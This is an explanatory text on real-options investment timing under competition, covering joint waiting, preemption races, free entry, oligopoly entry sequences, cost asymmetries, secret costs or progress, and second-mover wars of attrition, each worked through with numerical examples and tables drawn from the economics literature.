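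Because idle laboratories earn nothing, Steg classed Weeds's model with the market-entry games in which firms cannot avoid preemption. But his version of the model applies the higher discount rate from the start, whereas Weeds applied it only after a firm had invested. This later timing makes joint waiting possible in Weeds's model.

Waiting together is not ideal even for the firms. A company that owned both laboratories would start one project when the patent was worth about 750 and the second at about 2,090. Rivals cannot easily agree on who goes first, so they delay the first project too long and then start the second too soon.

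### What decides between waiting and racing

Fudenberg and Tirole argued that when one equilibrium is better for every player than all the others, it is the most reasonable one to expect. Weeds adopted this criterion, known as payoff dominance or Pareto dominance, and called a race somewhat irrational when joint waiting is available. Huisman and colleagues cited Thijssen's (2003) result that joint waiting is also risk dominant, which roughly means that it is the safer choice for a firm unsure which equilibrium its rival has in mind.

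The upgrade example shows why waiting together without an agreement is plausible at the start. At a demand of 3.2, a firm that moves first is worth 56. A firm that waits is worth 84 if its rival also waits and 56 if the rival moves, so it risks nothing by waiting.

Waiting is riskier when demand is higher. At a demand of 5.7, waiting together is worth 155, going first is worth 144, and being left behind is worth 122. A firm that can still go first should do so if it thinks the chance that its rival is about to move is more than about one in three. If a sole upgrader earned 2.5Y, which only just passes the test, even a slight suspicion would justify going first at a demand of 5.3. So even in a market that passes the test, managers may be unwise to wait if they distrust their rival.

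Talking may help the rivals settle on the same threshold, but it gives them little reason to trust each other. A firm that plans to upgrade at 5.7 also wants its rival to wait, so it has as much reason to promise to wait as a firm that intends to keep the promise. Only an enforceable agreement changes what a firm gains by breaking its promise.

Joint waiting also depends on how soon the rival responds. In the example, the laggard upgrades when demand reaches 8. If its response were delayed until demand passed about 9.1, going first would be more profitable than waiting, and joint waiting would no longer be an equilibrium. Secrecy could cause such a delay, since a firm cannot respond to a move it has not noticed. A difference in costs could too, because a firm that pays more for its upgrade waits longer. By Huisman and colleagues' formula, joint waiting remains an equilibrium here only if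 the cost gap is at most 14%. In their numerical example, the limit is 6%.

Suppose one firm's upgrade costs 115 while its rival's costs 100. The lower-cost firm now wants to lead. The other firm foresees this and would rather go first itself, so the lower-cost firm ends up upgrading at a demand of about 3.9 instead of 16. At a demand of 3.2, the lower-cost firm is worth about 75, less than the 84 it would be worth if its rival's upgrade also cost 100.

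Firms that invest repeatedly may alternate between preempting each other and waiting together. Boyer, Lasserre and Moreaux, in *A Dynamic Duopoly Investment Game without Commitment under Uncertain Market Expansion*, modelled two firms that add capacity in lumps as demand grows. They found equilibria with periods of preemption and periods of simultaneous investment, and called the simultaneous investment tacit collusion. The fact that two firms waited before one investment is therefore weak evidence that they will wait before the next.

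## Counting rivals: from two firms to a competitive industry

Two firms can wait together because each can see what the other does and respond. In an industry of fifty, a firm that holds back only leaves room for another. Competition removes most or all of the profit from waiting, at least when the firms are alike. But in the main models with many firms, they still wait to invest, holding out for more than a lone firm would need to break even.

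### Free entry removes the profit but not the delay

Leahy (1993), in *Investment in Competitive Equilibrium*, compared a lone firm that takes the path of prices as given with firms in a competitive industry, whose investments move the price. He found that the same investment rule can be right for both.

To see why, suppose a unit of capacity costs 100 and produces one unit of output a year forever. While nobody builds, the output price moves as demand did in the earlier example, and the discount rate is the same, so β is again 2. Any firm may build at any time. A firm that ignored everyone else's plans would face the lone firm's problem and build when the price reached 8.

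In a competitive industry, the price never goes above the level at which firms build, because new capacity arrives and stops it rising further. This cap makes a unit of capacity worth less than it would be without later entry, since its owner suffers every fall in the price but gets none of the rises above the cap. That alone would make firms demand a higher price before building. But later entry also makes waiting less attractive, since a firm that holds back can't hope to build when the price is above the cap. The two effects cancel exactly, so later entry doesn't change the price at which firms build.

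With the price capped at 8, a unit of capacity is worth 25P − 1.5625P² when the price is P. The first term is the unit's value if nobody else ever built. The second is the value lost to later entry, and it equals the value of the lone firm's option at the same level of demand.

| Price | Value of a unit if nobody else ever builds | Value of a unit with free entry | Gain from building now with free entry | Lone firm's gain from building now, less the value of its option |
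|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 75 | −25 | 0 − 25 = −25 |
| 5 | 125 | 85.9 | −14.1 | 25 − 39.1 = −14.1 |
| 6 | 150 | 93.8 | −6.3 | 50 − 56.3 = −6.3 |
| 8 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 − 100 = 0 |

The last two columns are the same, so the two firms build at the same moment. The lone firm loses by building at 6 because it gives up a valuable option. The competitive firm has no valuable option to give up, but it loses just as much because the unit is worth less than it costs. At a price of 8, the lone firm ends up 100 richer than before it found the opportunity, while the competitive firm breaks even.

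In the example, firms don't build at a price of 7 because each would lose about 1.6 on every unit it built. Someone judging the industry by its prices could wrongly conclude that they are restricting supply, since interest on a unit's cost is only 4 a year.

### A few firms that expand in small steps

Most industries lie between a single firm and free entry. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, analysed a fixed number of identical firms that can add capacity in very small steps. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the market sets the price. A firm that already has capacity has a reason to hold back that a newcomer lacks, because its new output lowers the price of everything else it sells.

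How much this matters depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose it is 1.5. If a monopolist expands output by 1%, the price falls by two thirds of 1%, so revenue rises by only a third of 1%. The monopolist in effect keeps a third of the price of each new unit and needs three times the competitive price before it builds. With two equal firms, each bears only half of the damage to the price and keeps two thirds. For n firms and an elasticity of γ, the price at which they build is

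8 × nγ/(nγ − 1)

| Number of firms | Share of the price that a firm keeps on a new unit | Firms build at a price of | Value of a unit at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 24 | 300 |
| 2 | 67% | 12 | 150 |
| 5 | 87% | 9.2 | 115 |
| 10 | 93% | 8.6 | 107 |
| No limit | 100% | 8 | 100 |

The monopolist here waits much longer than the lone firm in the earlier example, which had only one project and so no other sales to protect. Competing firms invest sooner than this monopolist. A second firm halves the price at which building starts, and the next eight firms together lower it by less than a third.

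Grenadier concluded that competition drastically erodes the value of the option to wait and pushes firms close to investing at zero net present value. In the example, net present value is zero at a price of 8 if the firm accounts for what its rivals will build. Economists who cite Grenadier's result sometimes treat it as a return to the textbook rule, which puts the price at 4. A manager who ignored rivals' plans and built at 4 would pay 100 for a unit worth about 83 with two firms and 75 under free entry.

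### What changes when rivals react

Grenadier's firms follow open-loop strategies. Each firm commits at the start to a plan that sets its capacity for every possible course of demand, and keeps to it whatever the others build. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, objected that these plans stop being best replies once firms can respond to each other. Any firm could then invest a little sooner, preempt its rivals' investments and take their growth opportunities. Reinganum's model of technology adoption had the same weakness, because its firms committed to adoption dates and so never raced.

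When the two firms build at a price of 12, a new unit is worth 150 and costs 100. Each firm holds back from building more because its rival will build regardless, so extra output would lower the price of both firms' existing output. Now suppose the rival watches the price and builds only when it reaches 12. If the first firm adds an extra unit, the price stays below 12 a little longer and the rival builds one unit fewer, so the future price hardly changes. The first firm gains 50, its older capacity loses almost nothing, and the rival bears the loss. Both firms can see this, so each wants to build the other's share as well as its own, and to build earlier.

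Back and Paulsen found strategies that are best replies even when firms can react to each other, and these strategies produce the perfectly competitive outcome. The option to delay is then worth nothing, and every firm follows the net present value rule. So even a small number of firms may lose the whole profit from waiting. In the example, they still wait to build until the price reaches 8, twice the price that would cover the interest on their costs.

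Other outcomes are also possible. In *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, Novy-Marx (2009) studied two firms of different sizes in the same kind of market. In one family of equilibria, the smaller firm builds just enough, just early enough, to stop the larger one from taking the next opportunity. Some of these equilibria lead to the competitive outcome. The one that is best for both firms leads to the same investment as Grenadier's plans, without either firm having to commit to them. If each firm responds instantly when the other stops holding back, the two can share a monopolist's profits. In the example, two firms that see each other's capacity might therefore start building at a price of 8, 12 or 24.

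Novy-Marx declined to say which equilibrium firms would choose, but he doubted the shared monopoly because it requires each firm to observe its rivals perfectly and retaliate immediately. Joint waiting between two firms has the same weakness, and each additional firm gives the others one more rival to watch.

Novy-Marx argued mainly against an older theory in which the first firm in a market builds so much that the second stays small for good. With fixed demand and an elasticity of 1.5, his formulas give the first firm about 56% of total capacity. The theory assumes that the market stops changing. If demand keeps moving or capital wears out, there is always another opportunity to compete for, and the smaller firm can build before the larger one closes it off. Moving first then gives no lasting advantage through the effect of capacity on prices, though Novy-Marx allowed that a first mover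 may still gain in other ways, for instance if customers prefer the product most other people use.

### Differences between firms bring the profit back

City centres contain empty lots that their owners could profitably build on today. Much of the price of such a lot reflects the chance to put up a better building later. Buyers pay for this chance even though property development has many competitors, so competition does not always destroy the value of waiting.

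Novy-Marx (2007), in *An Equilibrium Model of Investment Under Uncertainty*, attributed this to differences between firms. His model has an unlimited number of firms, none of which can influence the price, but option premiums remain significant and firms turn down some projects with positive net present value. When he calibrated his model and the standard model without competition to the same observable data, the premiums in his model were at least as large.

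A draft of the paper, Novy-Marx (2003), illustrated the reasoning with an empty lot next to a fifteen-storey apartment building. If there is demand for a thirty-storey office tower, both owners could build one. But the neighbour would have to demolish the apartments first and lose their rents, so the owner of the empty lot doesn't really compete with the neighbour for this project. The neighbour may compete for a later one, perhaps a sixty-storey tower, once the empty lots are gone. Similarly, Boeing already sold a jumbo jet and would have damaged that business by launching a new one, whereas Airbus had no jumbo sales to lose.

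To see the size of the effect in the running example, suppose a district has one small empty lot left, and every other owner would have to demolish a building worth 60 before spending 100 on a new one. Their total cost is 160 each, so by Leahy's reasoning they cap the price at 12.8 instead of 8. The owner of the empty lot still does best to build at 8, when the new building is worth 137.5 and the gain is 37.5. The gain would have been 100 with no competition, and zero if the neighbours had nothing to demolish.

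Novy-Marx argued that Leahy's and Grenadier's results come from their assumption that a firm can add any amount of capacity at a constant cost per unit without harming its existing business. In his model, a firm has to abandon its old project to start a new one, and larger projects cost more per unit. Firms then expand in large steps and at different times. Identical firms cannot all follow the same strategy in equilibrium, and firms tend to choose projects that set them apart from their competitors.

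Firms may even wait longer than the standard theory predicts. An industry can quickly add capacity when demand rises, which limits price increases, but it cannot remove capacity when demand falls, so prices drop further. Large drops are therefore more likely than large rises, which gives firms another reason to delay. In this model, firms always expect the price to fall after they build, so a slump after a wave of construction is poor evidence that developers made a mistake.

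### Why a third rival can delay the first entry

When firms expand in small steps, no firm has the market to itself, and adding firms moves the investment price smoothly towards its limit. When each firm instead enters once, with a single large investment, the first has the market to itself until the next enters, and two firms race for that head start. The value of the head start depends on how soon the next firm enters, which depends on how many others are waiting behind it.

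*Preemption with an endogenously sunk cost* (Ruble, 2019) connects the two kinds of investment by letting the steps of a preemption race become arbitrarily small. The firm that is ahead then invests gradually, always just enough to keep its rival from entering, and enters the market when it would have if it had ignored the threat of its rival's entry.

Bouis, Huisman and Kort (2006), in *Investment in Oligopoly under Uncertainty*, solved the case of large investments for any number of identical firms. As with two firms, the solution starts from the last entrant, which waits like a lone firm with a small share of the market. Each earlier entrant invests when demand reaches the level that makes it indifferent between entering now and taking the next place in the sequence.

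With β at 2, this condition becomes very simple. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the thresholds of two successive entrants, and the earlier one earns DY a year until the next arrives, then

1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ = D/4

With two firms, the follower enters when demand reaches 16. The leader earns Y while it is alone, so 1/Y₁ = 1/4 − 1/16 and it enters at 5.33, as before. Now suppose there are three firms, each earning a third of Y once all three are in the market. The third firm waits until demand reaches 24. The second enters at 12, because 1/8 − 1/24 = 1/12, and the first enters at 6. The next table extends the calculation to more firms, again assuming that those in the market share a total profit of Y equally.

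| Number of firms | First entry at | Second entry at | Last entry at | Combined value of all firms when demand is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | none | 8 | 25 |
| 2 | 5.33 | 16 | 16 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 5.65 | 13.7 | 32 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 5.85 | 12.6 | 40 | 5 |
| 10 | 5.75 | 13.1 | 80 | 2.5 |

Adding a third firm to a two-firm market makes the first firm enter later. The second and third firms now race for second place, so the second entry comes at a demand of 12 instead of 16. The leader can expect less time alone in the market, so firms have less reason to race to be first. Adding a fourth firm makes the third entry earlier and the second later, which gives the leader more time alone and makes the first entry earlier again. These swings shrink as the number of firms grows, and the demand at which the first firm enters settles at about 5.8.

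The last column shows that the firms' combined value falls steadily toward zero as their number grows, even though the demand level at which the first firm enters barely changes beyond three firms. With ten firms, the combined value is a tenth of what one firm would have had, and the first firm still waits until demand is more than 40% above the lone firm's break-even point of 4.

Bouis and colleagues found the same zigzag in a numerical example with up to ten firms and somewhat different assumptions about demand. An investment of 10 brings a lone firm a net gain of 7.58 when it invests. The first of two firms gains only 0.20, and the first of ten less than 0.001. By their figures, the first of ten firms enters when demand reaches about two thirds of the lone firm's threshold, still 18% above the level at which a permanent monopolist would break even. They remarked that a policymaker who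 wants a market to open early should hope for a small, even number of competitors.

They called this pattern the accordion effect, because a change in conditions squeezes some of the gaps between entries and stretches the others. Suppose each firm would earn only a quarter of Y with three firms in the market, perhaps because the third starts a price war. The third firm then enters at 32 instead of 24. The second firm expects to have only one competitor for longer, so it enters at 10.7 instead of 12. The first firm therefore has less time alone, and it enters at 6.4 instead of 6.

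### When several firms enter at once

Strong enough competition to be the second entrant eliminates the race to be first. Suppose each firm would earn 0.7Y with two firms in the market and Y/3 with three. The second firm would then enter when demand reaches 7.5, below the 8 at which a monopolist facing no threat of entry would want to start. No firm gains by entering earlier to have the market briefly to itself, so two firms enter together at 7.5 and the third follows at 24. If only two firms were competing, the first would enter at 6.2.

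For three firms and a β of 2, the formula of Bouis and colleagues implies that the first two enter together if a firm with one competitor earns at least the average of what it would earn alone and what it would earn with two competitors. In the example, that average is two thirds of Y. Greater uncertainty lowers the profit required for joint entry. At a volatility of 10%, firms that would earn 0.7Y each as a pair enter separately, at about 5.4 and 6.1, but at 20% they enter together.

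An additional rival doesn't always delay the first entry. If two firms would earn 0.9Y each but three would earn only 0.1Y each, every firm has a strong incentive not to come third. Two firms then enter when demand reaches 4.7, whereas with only two firms in the game the first would have waited until 7.3. Predicting the first entry therefore requires knowing how much each further entry would cut profits, as well as the number of rivals. For markets in which firms compete by choosing quantities, Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2013), in *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game*, showed that having more than two competitors does not bring the first entry forward. They also found that every entry except the first comes earlier than is best for society.

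Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler later proved, in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (2014), that clusters can occur without any uncertainty, in a model where the cost of investing falls over time. In one of their examples, a firm earns 440 a year alone and 150 with two competitors. The first two firms invest at the same moment if a pair would earn at least about 280 each, and at different times otherwise. With more firms, a cluster can be any size and can form anywhere in the sequence except at the end, because the last firm has no reason to hurry. If the market has room for only some of the firms, a cluster can form at the end too, because firms race for the last profitable place.

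Their proof also shows that rent equalization holds for any number of firms if those that have not yet invested earn a constant amount, whatever the others do, and if investing at the very start is too expensive for anyone.

These clusters differ from the accidental joint entry that can happen when a market opens suddenly. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler ruled out such accidents by assuming that if several firms try to invest at once, one succeeds and the others can then reconsider. In a cluster, the others still want to invest. Firms can cluster this way even when they learn nothing from a rival's investment and only lose by it. This offers another explanation for the finding that banks became quicker to install cash machines, and shops to install optical scanners, once a competitor had done so. Researchers had often inferred from that finding that firms learn from one another or benefit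 from one another's investments.

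## Measuring how large a lead restores the option to wait

Two identical firms race because each would invest first if the other held back. If one firm has higher costs, investing first becomes worthwhile for it only at a higher level of demand, and its rival can safely wait until demand is just below that level. Even a cost lead too small to keep the other firm out of the market therefore lets the lower-cost firm wait somewhat longer.

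Pawlina and Kort (2004), in *Real Options in an Asymmetric Duopoly*, worked out how large a lead restores the option to wait. They measured the lead as the difference between the two firms' investment costs. One firm may have a lower cost because it borrows more cheaply, adapts faster to new methods or has a government guarantee. An earlier investment may also lower its cost. Some manufacturers gained little from the electronically controlled equipment they installed in the 1970s, but it let them adopt microprocessors sooner and more cheaply in the 1980s.

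### The cost gap in the entry example

Suppose entry costs 100 for one firm and K for its rival. If the rival led, the low-cost firm would follow when demand, Y, reached 16, as before, so leading is worth 25Y − K − 0.78125Y² to the rival. If the rival followed, it would wait until demand reached 0.16K, so following is worth 39.0625Y²/K. With K at 120, both values equal 15.6 when demand is 6.92. Below that level the rival would rather follow, so the low-cost firm can wait until demand gets there. It never waits beyond 8, the threshold it would choose if its rival posed no threat of entering first.

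| Rival's extra cost | First entry at | Second entry at | Low-cost firm's value when demand is 4 | Rival's value when demand is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.33 | 16 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 6.08 | 17.6 | 11.1 | 5.7 |
| 20% | 6.92 | 19.2 | 14.0 | 5.2 |
| 31% | 8.00 | 20.9 | 15.5 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 8.00 | 24 | 16.7 | 4.2 |

Once the cost gap reaches about 31%, the low-cost firm waits as long as a firm without rivals. Its rival would still like to lead at some levels of demand above 8, but the low-cost firm has already invested by then. Once the gap exceeds 50%, the rival doesn't want to lead at any level of demand.

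Entering at 5.33 instead of 8 costs the leader 6.25 in today's money. A cost advantage of only 10% recovers 60% of that loss, and a 20% advantage recovers 90%, because a firm that enters slightly below its ideal threshold loses very little.

Rent equalization also disappears, since Pawlina and Kort proved that with any cost gap, the low-cost firm invests first and is better off than if it had followed. If demand rises from a low level, the firms no longer risk investing together by mistake. That risk can return if a market opens suddenly. For example, at a demand of 8, a rival with 20% higher costs would value leading at 30 and following at 21, so both firms would want to lead.

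The lead a firm needs depends mainly on how much the second entry cuts profits. If two firms earned only 0.25Y each, leading would be more attractive to the rival, and the cost gap would have to reach 59% before the low-cost firm could wait until Y reached 8. If the first entrant kept the whole market permanently, the rival would gain nothing by following and would lead as soon as it broke even, so its costs would have to be twice the low-cost firm's. Volatility matters much less, since the necessary gap in the original example is 26% at a volatility of 10% and 33% at 32.7%.

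One can also measure a lead in years. In Steg's example of a technology that gets about 8% cheaper each year, a lone firm adopts after 15 years and the first of two equal rivals after 7. If one firm is two years behind, meaning that it always pays the price its competitor could have paid two years earlier, the first adoption comes after about 10 years. The laggard must be nearly five years behind before the leader can wait the full 15.

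### Three outcomes when firms already have profits

Firms that already sell in a market may also wait together, so Pawlina and Kort distinguished three outcomes. In the simultaneous equilibrium, the firms invest together at a late date. In the preemptive equilibrium, both would like to lead, and the low-cost firm invests just before its rival would. In the sequential equilibrium, the rival never wants to lead, so the low-cost firm invests at the date that is best for it.

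Two critical values of the cost ratio, the rival's cost divided by the low-cost firm's, separate these outcomes. In the D notation used earlier, where the first digit stands for the firm's own upgrade and the second for its rival's, the sequential equilibrium begins at a ratio of

κ* = [(w^β − 1)/(β(w − 1))]^(1/(β−1)), where w = (D10 − D01)/(D11 − D01)

With β at 2, this is simply (w + 1)/2. The simultaneous equilibrium requires a ratio below κ**, which for the same β is

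κ** = 2(D11 − D01)/(D10 + D11 − 2D00)

In the entry example, κ* is 1.5 and κ** is below 1, which again rules out joint waiting. In the upgrade example, where a sole upgrader earns 2.25Y, κ** is 1.14 and κ* is 1.375. The next table shows what happens as the rival's upgrade becomes more expensive, assuming the firms wait together whenever they can. The values are for a demand of 3.2 and include present profits.

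| Rival's extra cost | Outcome | First upgrade at | Low-cost firm's value | Rival's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simultaneous | 16 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| 10% | Simultaneous | 16 | 84.0 | 83.6 |
| 15% | Preemptive | 3.9 | 74.5 | 61.5 |
| 25% | Preemptive | 4.6 | 81.9 | 64.9 |
| 35% | Preemptive | 5.6 | 86.6 | 68.8 |
| 50% | Sequential | 6.4 | 89.0 | 70.7 |

As before, the firms wait together only until the gap passes 14%. The race that follows leaves both worse off, so a setback to one firm can also hurt its competitor.

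Once the firms are racing, the rival gains from an increase in its own cost. A rival that pays 35% more than the low-cost firm is worth 68.8, while one that pays 15% more is worth 61.5. The higher the rival's cost, the less the low-cost firm has to hurry, and the longer the rival keeps its present profits. Pawlina and Kort found that this benefit outweighs the extra expense until the rival's cost is high enough to bring about the sequential equilibrium. Beyond that point, higher costs hurt the rival. In the entry example, the rival has no present profits to protect, so higher costs always hurt it.

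Pawlina and Kort also asked what firms would bid for a subsidy that turned one of two equal firms into the low-cost leader. In their example, the subsidy cuts the cost of investing from $120 million to $100 million and has a present value of about $7.1 million. Winning it makes a firm worth $10.2 million more than the loser, so a firm would pay about $3 million more than the subsidy's present value to become the leader.

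If the investment is cheap, customers can gain more from an earlier upgrade than the firms lose, as in Huisman and colleagues' model. Pawlina and Kort concluded that in that case a government may do better to help one firm than to give both equal access to a technology.

### When firms do not know each other's costs

Bolivia's government offered El Mutún, an enormous iron ore deposit, to private investors in the 1980s, but none took it for two decades. In late 2005, as commodity prices rose, the Brazilian company EBX took it ahead of rivals based in China and India (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010, *Preemption games*). A company in such a contest may know its own costs well but can only guess at its rivals'.

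Lambrecht and Perraudin (1999), in *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information*, modelled this situation for an opportunity that only one firm can take. Each firm knows its own cost and the range of costs its rival might have. Whenever demand reaches a new high and the rival still hasn't moved, the firm learns that the rival's cost is higher than it might have been. The firm should invest when demand reaches its break-even level multiplied by

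(β + h)/(β + h − 1)

Here h measures the danger of losing the race. If h is 1, there is about a 1% chance that the rival invests when demand rises 1% to a new high. Because h adds to β, it reduces the value of waiting in the same way as a higher discount rate.

A firm with a cost of 100 breaks even at 4. When β is 2 and h is 1, it invests at 6. If both firms had a cost of 100 and knew it, each would undercut the other until one invested at 4 and gained nothing. Secrecy about costs therefore delays the first investment between equal firms and preserves some of the value of waiting.

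For a firm that is well ahead, secrecy has the opposite effect. If the firm knew that its rival's cost was 200, it could wait until 8, but without that knowledge it still invests at 6. In Lambrecht and Perraudin's simplest case, an h of 1 means that half of the possible rivals with costs above any given level have costs more than twice that level. A firm that invests at 6 therefore has an even chance of being far enough ahead to have waited until 8.

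Competing firms wait longer to invest when they are less able to guess each other's costs. In Lambrecht and Perraudin's calculations, a lone firm invests on average at 56% above its break-even level. Two rivals wait for 30% above it if costs vary widely, but for only 4% if costs are similar.

A laboratory experiment supports the main predictions. In an early version of *Preemption Games*, Anderson and colleagues describe randomly matching 72 people into 600 groups of three. Each person knew only their own cost, and the first to invest took the whole payoff. Competition drastically lowered the value at which people invested, and the person with the lowest cost usually invested first. Changing the drift and volatility affected people who invested without rivals but not those in groups of three. The formula suggests why, since lowering β from 2 to 1.5 raises a lone firm's multiple from 2 to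 3 but leaves the multiple at about 1.1 if h is 8.

### When progress is secret

In research, a lead can change from month to month, and a competitor may not see it. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) studied two players who each accumulate improvements that arrive at random and remain secret. Either player can end the game at any time, for instance by patenting what it has. They found an equilibrium in which each player stops once its own progress passes a threshold that falls over time. The longer the race lasts, the more progress a player's rival has probably made, so the player becomes willing to stop with less progress of its own.

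Suppose two laboratories each make about one improvement a year, and each improvement adds 1 on average to the value of the laboratory's invention. Research is free, the discount rate is 4% and the loser gets nothing. A laboratory without a rival would patent once its invention was worth 25, when a year's expected improvement just covers the interest lost by waiting. Under Hopenhayn and Squintani's formulas, two rivals also start with a patenting threshold of almost 25, because neither expects the other to patent so soon after starting. The threshold then falls towards about 1, as each comes to expect that its rival's next improvement will end the race.

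If the laboratories could see each other's progress, they would not wait past the point where the two inventions were together worth about 1.9, which they would reach within a year and a half on average. Secrecy delays the first move because neither laboratory knows whether its rival is about to patent, so the fear of preemption builds gradually.

The first move still comes too early for the laboratories' joint interest. A company that owned both would keep waiting for a value of about 25. Hopenhayn and Squintani proved that rivals who keep their progress secret always stop too soon if the loser's payoff doesn't depend on the quality of the winner's invention. They also argued that leaks make firms patent smaller advances, and suggested that this might help explain why patenting accelerated from the mid-1980s.

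### Leads that do not last or are not there

A firm can use a lead to wait only if it expects to keep the lead. Suppose that in the entry example the rival cannot enter yet but may catch up at any moment, and that both firms would then race. If the rival needs ten years on average to catch up, the leader enters when demand reaches 7.1 instead of 8. If it needs two years, the leader enters at 6.3, and if it needs one year, at 6.1. Equal firms would race at 5.33, so even a lead that will probably be gone in a year or two lets the firm wait for higher demand, but the firm loses most of the extra waiting that a lasting lead would allow.

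Some models make a lead look safer than this. Hopenhayn and Squintani pointed to Harris and Vickers's 1985 model, in which two firms take turns making costly steps towards a finish line, and one gives up as soon as the other is ahead. In Harris and Vickers's 1987 version, firms don't know how long each step will take, and the firm that is behind doesn't quit at once.

Overestimating a lead costs more than underestimating it. Suppose a firm believes that its rival's entry cost is 20% higher than its own and plans to enter when demand reaches 6.92, but the true gap is 10%. The rival enters first, and the firm's position at a demand of 4 is worth 6.25 instead of 11.1. If the firm instead enters at 6.08 when the gap is 20%, its position is worth 12.1 instead of 14.0. A firm unsure which gap is right should enter at 6.08 if it thinks the chance of a 10% gap is more than about 28%.

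A firm may not know whether it has a rival. In Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2010), *Potential Competition in Preemption Games*, two players each get the same idea at a random, secret time, and a player learns that it had a competitor only if the competitor moves first. A player with the idea can act almost as if it were alone when such ideas are rare, but faces the full preemption race when they are frequent. The longer the players wait, the more likely both are to have had the idea. After a certain date, the risk of losing outweighs the gain from further delay, so a player moves as soon as it has the idea.

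A large lead over one competitor is also of little use if another is close behind, because when costs are known, the nearest rival limits how long the firm can wait. Adding a second rival equally far behind hardly changes the result. If each firm would earn a third of Y once all three were in the market, the low-cost firm would need a lead of 33% over both rivals to wait for 8, instead of 31% over one.

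When costs are secret, each additional rival makes the first firm invest earlier. Lambrecht and Perraudin's formula captures this by multiplying h by the number of rivals. A firm that invests at 6 against one rival invests at 5.3 against two, at 5 against three and at 4.4 against ten. With very many rivals, it invests as soon as it breaks even, at 4. The winner here can invest much earlier than Leahy's competitive firms, which wait until 8, because, unlike them, it keeps the whole market and gains from every later rise in demand.

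## Checking whether it pays to move second

So far we have assumed that a firm's entry cost is the same whether it moves first or second, but in many markets it isn't. The first firm has to develop the product and learn what customers want, while a later entrant can copy what worked and avoid what failed. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2023), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages*, gave the example of Zantac, an ulcer drug that succeeded as a second mover, and cited similar evidence from oil and gas drilling. They concluded that the familiar result that competition makes firms invest too early depends on both firms paying the same entry cost.

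If following is cheap enough, each firm would rather the other moved first, a situation game theorists call a war of attrition. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the idea in 1974 to describe two animals fighting over prey, each hoping the other will give up. Between firms, the loser is the one that gives up waiting and invests.

### What a discount for the follower does

Suppose that in the entry example the first firm still pays 100, but whichever firm comes second pays only K. The follower then enters when demand reaches 0.16K. Below that level, leading and following are worth

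L = 25Y − 100 − 78.125Y²/K

F = 39.0625Y²/K

A lower K makes following more valuable. It also makes leading less valuable, because the follower enters sooner. Leading is worth more than following only between two levels of demand, which move closer together as K falls. When K is 75, they meet at a demand of 8.

| Follower's discount | Leading beats following when demand is between | First entry | Follower enters at | Each firm's value when demand is 4 |
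|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.33 and 16 | at 5.33 | 16 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 5.68 and 13.5 | at 5.68 | 14.4 | 6.9 |
| 20% | 6.40 and 10.7 | at 6.40 | 12.8 | 7.8 |
| 25% | equal at 8, otherwise never | at 8 | 12 | 8.3 |
| 30% | never | at random, from 8 | 11.2, or at once if demand is higher | 7.1 |
| 40% | never | at random, from 16 | at once | 6.3 |

A moderate discount benefits both firms because each has less reason to hurry. The first entry moves closer to the lone firm's threshold, and a discount of 25% brings it exactly there. Larger discounts shrink the benefit. Once the follower saves a third or more, each firm is worth 6.25, the same as with no discount, because the firms lose all the gain from cheaper entry by waiting for each other.

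### Why entry becomes random

With a discount above 25%, neither firm wants to lead at any level of demand, but neither earns anything unless one leads. Dai, Jiang and Wang found an equilibrium in which identical firms resolve this by entering at random, each with a certain probability per year.

Suppose demand is 16 and the follower gets a 40% discount on the entry cost of 100, saving 40. A firm that enters will share the market at once and earn 8 a year, but it gives up 4 a year in interest on its 100, so waiting costs it 4 a year. If the rival has a 10% chance per year of entering first, waiting also brings an expected saving of 4 a year, and the firm is indifferent. Each firm is then willing to enter at random, at the 10% rate that keeps the other indifferent. If demand stayed at 16, the market would remain empty for another five years on average, although a lone firm would have entered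 when demand reached 8.

Higher demand makes entry more likely, because waiting costs more. A larger discount for the follower makes entry less likely. If the follower saved 60 instead of 40, each firm would enter at a rate of only 6.7% a year at the same level of demand.

*Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022), showed how to solve such a game in two steps when the follower pays at most half as much as the leader. Random entry begins at the level of demand where a lone firm would enter if it expected only half the market. The entry rate is then a firm's yearly profit after interest, divided by what the follower saves.

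The delays can be long. In the 2023 paper's main illustration, the leader pays 60% more than the follower, demand grows by 2% a year and volatility is 10%. When demand has just passed the level at which random entry begins, there is a 4% chance that either firm enters within a year and a 19% chance within four years. Even if each firm's share of one year's profit would equal the follower's whole entry cost, there is a 4.5% chance that the market is still empty a year later. Dai and colleagues calculated that, with the same growth and volatility, waiting destroys up to 39% of the value that two cooperating firms would have. In the running example, the loss is 50%, the same as when two equal firms race.

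Agreeing on who goes first removes only part of the delay. With a discount of 40%, a firm that knew it had to lead would still wait until demand reached 16, because it would expect the follower to enter at once and take half the market. When demand is 4, the agreed leader is worth 6.25, the same as in the random equilibrium, and the follower is worth 8.75 instead of 6.25. A firm therefore loses nothing by agreeing to lead, though it would still prefer to follow. In simpler wars of attrition, where the loser has no option to wait, such an agreement removes the whole delay.

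### Five regions of demand

Behaviour is most complicated when the discount is just too small to stop the race, which in the example is between about 23% and 25%. With a discount of 24%, the equilibrium has five regions.

| Demand | What the firms do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 7.2 | Both wait | The market may still disappoint |
| 7.2 to 9.0 | Both try to lead | Leading is worth more than following |
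| 9.0 to 9.4 | Each enters at random | Following is worth slightly more, but a leader would have the market to itself for a while |
| 9.4 to 17.5 | Both wait | A leader would have little or no time alone |
| Above 17.5 | Each enters at random, and the other follows at once | Waiting for the discount has become expensive |

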